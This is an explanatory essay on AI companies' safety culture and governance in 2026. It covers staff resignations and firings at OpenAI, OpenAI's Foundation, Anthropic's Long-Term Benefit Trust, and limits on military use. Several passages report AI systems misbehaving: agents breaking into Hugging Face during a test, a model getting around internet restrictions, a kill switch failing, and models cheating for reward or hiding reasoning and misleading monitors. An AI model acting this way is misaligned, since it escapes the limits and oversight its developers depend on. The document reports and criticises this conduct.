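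By 2026 employees were criticising their companies much more openly. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives" (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). He did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). METR's account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face had alarmed him a few days earlier. Soon after he left, Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed slowing frontier research.

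David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about a month later with a more practical complaint. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches. Robinson argued in an essay for The Atlantic that new rules would not be enough because OpenAI's culture was at fault. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the essay at length.

OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches what goes wrong and improves the safeguards. Robinson thinks this worked for chatbots. But the method guarantees occasional failures, which are more dangerous when the system can hack computers and act without supervision. His examples include the July break-in, a model that got around its internet restrictions, and a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent.

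David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wants AI companies to work more like airports and nuclear power plants, whose operators expect people to make mistakes and arrange several safeguards so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. If one check misses such an error once in 100 times, two independent checks both miss it once in 10,000. In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson never knowingly met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

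The comparison is limited because those industries also went through a long period of trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that they learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. The arithmetic also holds only if the checks are independent, and a capable AI agent, unlike a tired mechanic, might look for a way past the second check. Robinson accepts that containment may fail for this reason. Before companies build significantly more capable systems, he also wants new science that would show whether models behave safely when nobody is watching. Mowshowitz thinks that Robinson still underestimates the problem, and that even a culture as careful as aviation's would be inadequate for superintelligence.

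An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI had indeed paused some training twice since July and had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the pauses followed incidents or evidence that a model had become dangerous, so they don't answer Robinson's complaint that OpenAI fixes problems only once they appear.

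People who had worked with Robinson disagreed about iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it a "massive success" and argued that it was how the company would have learned if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further. Brundage, who had left by then, regretted helping to popularise the term. He still thinks companies should learn from experience, but says the term became an excuse for releasing products with known flaws, which taught them nothing new. Achiam, who was still at OpenAI, called Robinson's central criticism "substantial and correct".

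Roon's argument is reasonable for chatbots but weaker for the incidents of 2026, because the worst of them happened before any release, while OpenAI was testing or training its agents. OpenAI could not have learned about those failures in time by studying products in use. It needed the kind of internal backup safeguards that Robinson was asking for.

### Three dismissals

Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been pressing the company to keep its models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had proposed that AI companies agree not to adopt designs that would hide this reasoning.

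*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes how OpenAI came to fire three researchers. On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

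The two sides give these accounts:

| | What the researcher recounts | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him he had used unapproved channels to talk to a third party. He was its technical contact for METR's investigation, on which Greenblatt worked | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information |
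| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had asked to lose that access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak received no written reasons, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), and believes OpenAI fired him for raising safety concerns. OpenAI's research leaders said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In a note reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They gave no details because they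 generally keep employment matters private.

A company has a legitimate reason to investigate a leak about its model designs, and disappearing messages make it harder to clear anyone. But safety researchers have good reasons to talk to outside investigators, and Korbak says that disappearing messages are ordinary security practice. Since OpenAI hasn't described the breach, outsiders can't tell whether it punished misconduct or dissent. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly wishing for a more innocent explanation, that the cause was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep.

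Wang said they were not the first to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that in April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, a former member, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner has since said he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

The dismissals may discourage dissent, whatever OpenAI intended. Korbak reports that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve readable reasoning, and to set out how staff may work with external safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed.

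In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and that clear written rules for talking to auditors would be better evidence. By the time of the Journal's article, OpenAI had made some progress on auditors by running a pilot that placed METR and Redwood Research staff inside the company, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

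### Staff doubts in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

The sources described two technical problems. The first is that as models get better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning, they also get better at cheating to get them, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. The second is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The three dismissed researchers had wanted to protect people's ability to see this kind of reasoning.

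Some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

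Two dozen anonymous sources can show that there is a debate and what it is about, but not how many employees take each side. A petition asking the US government to slow AI development gives a better idea of the numbers. Wang wrote in September that 1,386 people had signed it, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of the staff at frontier companies. That figure is still hard to interpret, because a person can want the government to slow every company down and still think their own employer's next model is safe to release. Many who share the signers' worries may also have preferred not to sign.

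### Who leaves and who stays

Resignations are a poor guide to opinion inside a company. Suppose Larch employs 100 safety researchers, and 40 of them think the company is reckless. Over a year, 10 of those 40 resign, and 3 of the other 60 leave for ordinary reasons. Ten of the 13 leavers, or 77%, think Larch is reckless, compared with 40% of the original staff. Among the 87 who remain, the share has fallen to 34%, although Larch has become no safer. Journalists who interview the leavers will overestimate how common this view was among the original 100, and managers who survey the remaining staff will underestimate it.

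People also left OpenAI for different reasons. At least seven researchers moved to Meta's superintelligence laboratory in the summer of 2025, according to digidai, and nothing suggests that they were protesting about safety. Leike joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. A person's motives for leaving and later employer don't make their factual claims false, and several people independently supported Leike's account of the compute shortage.

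Criticism deserves more weight when the critic risks losing something by making it. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who spoke out risked losing equity they had already earned. By 2026 that threat had mostly gone and many employees had sold shares, so former employees risked less by making the same criticism. A current employee still risks their job and any equity they have yet to earn.

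Many worried employees stay because they think the company will build the technology anyway, and they would rather have a careful person in their job than a careless one. This can be a good reason, but only while they keep the job and some influence. That gives them an incentive to let a small issue pass and save their objections for a bigger one, and they can reason the same way when the bigger one arrives. According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but found this next to impossible at OpenAI's speed.

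Others stay because they disagree with those who left about what would make the world safer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents (quoted in Willison 2026). If he is right, a researcher who resigns may slow work on these defences as well as the development of dangerous AI. Pachocki also wrote that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and in November he called for common limits across the industry. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, wrote about slowing down that "if we are to survive, we must pace the frontier".

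Ethical fading is unlikely to explain the companies' conduct in late 2026, because senior staff were talking publicly about the danger while they continued to build the models. Their behaviour fits the payoff table better, though a company that wanted credit for its concern without giving anything up would behave the same way.

An anonymous survey of all employees, run by an outside organisation, would measure staff opinion better than resignations or leaks do. But staff would have to trust the promise of anonymity, and some at OpenAI have recently seen investigators ask colleagues to unlock their phones.

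## Boards and trusts meant to outrank profit

An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous can object or resign, but a board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave much of that power to people with no financial stake in the company, so that someone could put the mission first when it conflicted with profit.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its Charter

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research group. A US nonprofit has no owners to receive its profits, and a state attorney general can sue it for using its assets for anything except its charitable purpose.

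In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in building AGI. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

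OpenAI's Charter requires it to give way to a careful competitor, which is roughly the reverse of Anthropic's 2024 escape clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was careless. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the condition is met, and its leaders would have to conclude that a rival shared their values, took enough care and was winning. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI is not publicly known to have considered applying the requirement to it.

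### How the profit cap worked

Donors gave OpenAI roughly $130 million in its early years, far less than it expected to need for computing power. So in March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million would keep the first $1 billion the stake earned, and the nonprofit would get the rest. If the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, although it reportedly agreed in 2023 to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double them in less than four years.

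The cap on returns would cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which made the promise easy to accept in 2019. But OpenAI was trying to build something that might earn that much, so the cap could take effect if the company succeeded.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

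### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. Investors had no vote, so the design worked in law.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have ended the deal. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

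Altman's dismissal was not clearly a conflict between mission and profit. The directors gave almost no reasons at the time. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. In 2024, however, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the dispute over candour was also about safety, because directors cannot assess dangers they are not told about.

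The directors' evidence had weaknesses. Sutskever had compiled a long memo on Altman's conduct, but later testified that much of the material came from Murati and that he had not checked all of it with the people involved. The directors might have kept more of the staff if they could have shown them a documented falsehood, but that probably would not have been enough, given how much money the staff stood to lose.

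Over the same weekend, OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic about a merger, and Amodei declined. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a rival, though the directors were looking for a new chief executive and were not applying the Charter.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025 it decided to keep the nonprofit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

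The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the business. The stake was then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Ordinary shares replaced the capped ones. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether the Foundation gained from giving up the caps depends on how well OpenAI does. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive, assuming the old caps together allowed investors and staff to receive $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. It leaves out the warrant and later share sales.

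| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the Foundation is better off if the total stays below about $1.35 trillion and worse off above that. It traded most of a possible fortune for a share of any success. That would be prudent for an ordinary charity, but OpenAI's original promise was about who would receive the wealth if AGI produced an enormous amount of it, and OpenAI gave up most of that promise.

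The Foundation kept control, and appoints every director of the business. The two attorneys general, Kathleen Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, also obtained several conditions:

- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
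- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes the board of the business. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on both.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

On paper, the committee's power to halt a release is the strongest safeguard in either company. But nearly all the directors sit on both boards, so a Foundation director who wants to overrule a business decision will usually have helped to make it.

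OpenAI also changed how it describes its mission. In its tax return for 2023, it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, filed after the restructuring, it aimed "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Critics noticed that "safely" was gone, but OpenAI had used the new wording in its Charter since 2018, and the attorneys general had just attached safety conditions to the company. The loss of the words about financial return is more significant, because the business now has shareholders who expect a return.

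### Whether the mission required the money

OpenAI argues that it could not have pursued its mission without investors. In 2024 it wrote that investors putting in such large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI also pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation would become one of the richest charities in the world.

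In April 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and former OpenAI employees were among those who replied in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that the nonprofit owed its duty to the public, not to OpenAI's competitive position, and that control of a company building AGI was worth more to the public than money for good causes.

Both sides can cite the Charter. In it, OpenAI says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, which supports raising as much money as that requires. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a careful rival, which makes sense only if staying ahead is a means and not the goal. OpenAI's argument has no natural limit, because if the mission requires OpenAI to be at the frontier, the mission can justify almost any concession that investors demand.

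The outcome of the negotiations supports part of the critics' case, because investors, including SoftBank, paid even though the Foundation kept control. OpenAI had therefore planned to give up more than investors turned out to require, although it did need to offer them something better than capped returns.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and others had abandoned a charitable mission he had paid for. OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict on 18 May 2026. On that ground, she dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, Fortune (2026) reported.

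Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and vowed to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) points out that an appeal court would almost certainly consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke its commitment to its mission, and a private lawsuit may never settle the question.

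The case made private papers public. In notes from 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to convert the nonprofit without Musk. OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers took such passages out of context and that Musk had himself wanted to control a for-profit version. The notes don't prove deception, but they count against ethical fading as an explanation, because at least one founder saw the moral question.

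### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware law requires the directors of public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI's business, to weigh profits, the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

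Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse money. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that an ordinary board would have breached its duty by refusing, even if the directors thought he would be bad for public debate. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

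The law does much less to stop directors who choose profit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many investors could sue. But most people buy shares to make money, and people an AI model might harm cannot sue on this ground. Courts also defer to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

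The few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little guidance because they are far smaller and don't claim that their products could be catastrophic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. In Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, she also describes Silicon Valley echo chambers whose leaders truly believe that their work benefits humanity, but might not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. That would be organisational self-deception, and a duty to balance interests would not prevent it, because sincere directors would think they were already balancing them.

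### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic recognised that its legal form was not enough. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the company's main innovation as the addition of the trust, which holds a special class of shares. The trust now has a single share, which carries no right to profits. Its five trustees vote it as a unit and have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

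Anthropic generally describes the trust as electing four of the seven directors, a majority, but the trust only nominates the fourth. Head Topics reports that appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors there, but exempts companies that a single holder controls, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust can therefore have a majority only if the founders also accept the fourth director.

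For much of 2026, directors chosen by Anthropic's trust were not a majority of the board. They gained a majority in mid-April, when the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan joined, but lost it about a month later, when Jay Kreps resigned in May. By 7 October the trustees had not replaced Kreps, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees had the power to fill the seat but failed to use it. loops also complained that Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement.

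*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei or stop a launch. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could advise against releasing it, and if the board ignored them, they could replace directors until a majority agreed to act. They could quickly replace the directors in three seats but would need the founders' consent for the fourth.

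The trustees' access to information has improved. In April 2026 the trust gained the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, according to the version history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The trust can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Previously, trustees who doubted the managers' account had no formal right under the policy to ask for another one. It is not yet clear whether they will request a review when a launch is pending.

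### What the share listing changed

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large it had to be. Critics worried that a few big investors might be enough to do this. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the 2026 filings show that dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders.

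The founders also gained a single controlling share, which lets them elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the share. Selling more shares to the public does not dilute it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

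The trust is now much safer from investors, because one founder can block its dissolution, but it also depends more on the founders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. The alliance would fail if even one founder sided with the trustees, because the founders would have to be unanimous, but the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI.

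The trust will become more independent when the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back their special share after another 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors. Until then, the trust is at its least independent, during the years when Anthropic expects to build its most dangerous models.

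On the eve of Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement, supported by Hart among others, that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The critics objected to the abandoned pause and to the race towards AI that improves itself. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models were safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Eleven days later, he announced the six-week training delay. The delay is evidence of how the founders will use their power, but nothing public suggests that the trust required it.

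### Who can say no

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses three and nominates a fourth, and the founders effectively choose three |
| Who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes | The board, or the Foundation's safety committee | The board |
| How separate the overseers are from the board | Most Foundation directors sit on both boards | The trustees are a separate body |
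| Main source of information | The company's own reports and staff | The company's briefings and Risk Reports, with a right to request outside review |
| Known refusals | Altman's dismissal in 2023, reversed within five days | None |

OpenAI's committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, and two attorneys general can enforce the conditions behind it. Anthropic is not a charity, so no attorney general has the same authority over its mission. But its trustees are further from management, and people who did not approve a launch should find it easier to object to it.

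Boards and trusts both depend on the company for most of what they know. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had to rely on what executives brought them. OpenAI's new safety rules don't require the board's safety committee to help decide whether a model is safe enough to proceed, and the committee can't halt a release if it learns of a problem after the launch.

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have blocked a release. That could mean managers never proposed anything the overseers thought unsafe, or that they dropped such plans before anyone had to refuse. It could also mean the overseers did not want to test their power. Minutes of their meetings would help distinguish these explanations, but neither company publishes them.

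Any board that dismissed a chief executive today would face employees with far more to lose than in 2023. Anthropic's employees now hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to Head Topics, which is well over twice what OpenAI was worth in 2023.

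## Limits on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google employees pushed their company towards caution in 2018, unlike the OpenAI employees who helped to defeat their board in 2023. Google was supplying some of the software for Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in 2017 to use machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google said it would let the contract lapse in 2019.

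### Google's weapons pledge

A week later Pichai published principles for Google's AI work, with a list of applications that the company would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

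The list still allowed a good deal of military work. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage is not itself a weapon, so the pledge might not have ruled out Maven.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and also that parts of the contract required certifications it did not have. Without them Google might not have won, so it may have given up little by withdrawing.

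Google later moved back towards government and defence customers. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing Pentagon cloud work worth up to $9 billion. Its staff also had much less influence than in 2018. When employees held sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people.

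Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing to lead in AI as geopolitics grew more complex. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google now promised human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

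Google may have honestly changed its mind. Since 2018, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and many people with no financial interest in weapons had concluded that democracies needed better ones. Hassabis had apparently changed his position too, since DeepMind's founders reportedly made Google promise, when it bought the laboratory in 2014, that the military would not use their technology. But the need to defend democracies is a much stronger argument for building weapons than for dropping a promise not to support surveillance that breaks international norms. Google could reply that its general commitment to human rights still covers such surveillance, but a general commitment is harder to enforce than a ban.

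In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI had received a similar contract in June. In December the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Most of this work might have been acceptable under Google's 2018 principles, but Google no longer had to argue that it was, because it had removed the list of prohibited uses.

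### OpenAI's change of policy

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI removed those words in a rewrite it presented as a clarification, but kept a ban on using its models to harm people or to develop or use weapons. It said it wanted to permit national-security work that suited its mission, and was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cybersecurity.

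In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. OpenAI considered this consistent with its policy because the systems would protect people from drones. Its June 2025 contract covered "warfighting" as well as administration. OpenAI had gone from a ban on military use to a military contract in 17 months, without facing a public ultimatum from the government.

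### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic never promised to stay out of defence. Judge Rita Lin set out the history of its government work in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Its terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations.

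Two limits remained throughout. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained them (the Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War):

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Anthropic supports lawful intelligence work against foreign targets, but not mass surveillance of Americans. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life.
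- **Fully autonomous weapons.** These are weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and both select and attack targets. Amodei thinks they may prove critical to national defence, but that current AI is too unreliable to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable.

Anthropic's surveillance limit is based on a principle about democracy, while its weapons limit is based on a judgement about today's technology. Anthropic could therefore drop the weapons limit without breaking its word if the technology changes.

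### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it could put Claude on GenAI.mil only if it removed all its restrictions and allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to Judge Lin, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the military's partners from working with it. He might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies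 to supply what it needs.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive this label publicly, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

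Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. After criticism that these limits merely restated existing law, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Altman admitted the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In a leaked post to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the post's tone and offered to supply Claude at nominal cost while the military found a replacement.

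The lawsuits that followed made public a company's private correspondence about a promise, which outsiders rarely see. In emails to the Pentagon between December and March, Amodei gave the same reasons for the limits that he gave in public, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. If Anthropic had been using the limits mainly for publicity or as a bargaining position, the emails would probably have shown it, so they are good evidence that the company meant what it said.

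### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision on military information systems, first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
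| Does Anthropic fit? | No, because it was open about its limits and sabotaged nothing | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Why the government acted | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

The Washington judges relied on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers anyone who might manipulate how a product is designed or works to disrupt its use. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training a model to refuse tasks to be manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and said they did not disagree with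 the Californian ruling on the other law.

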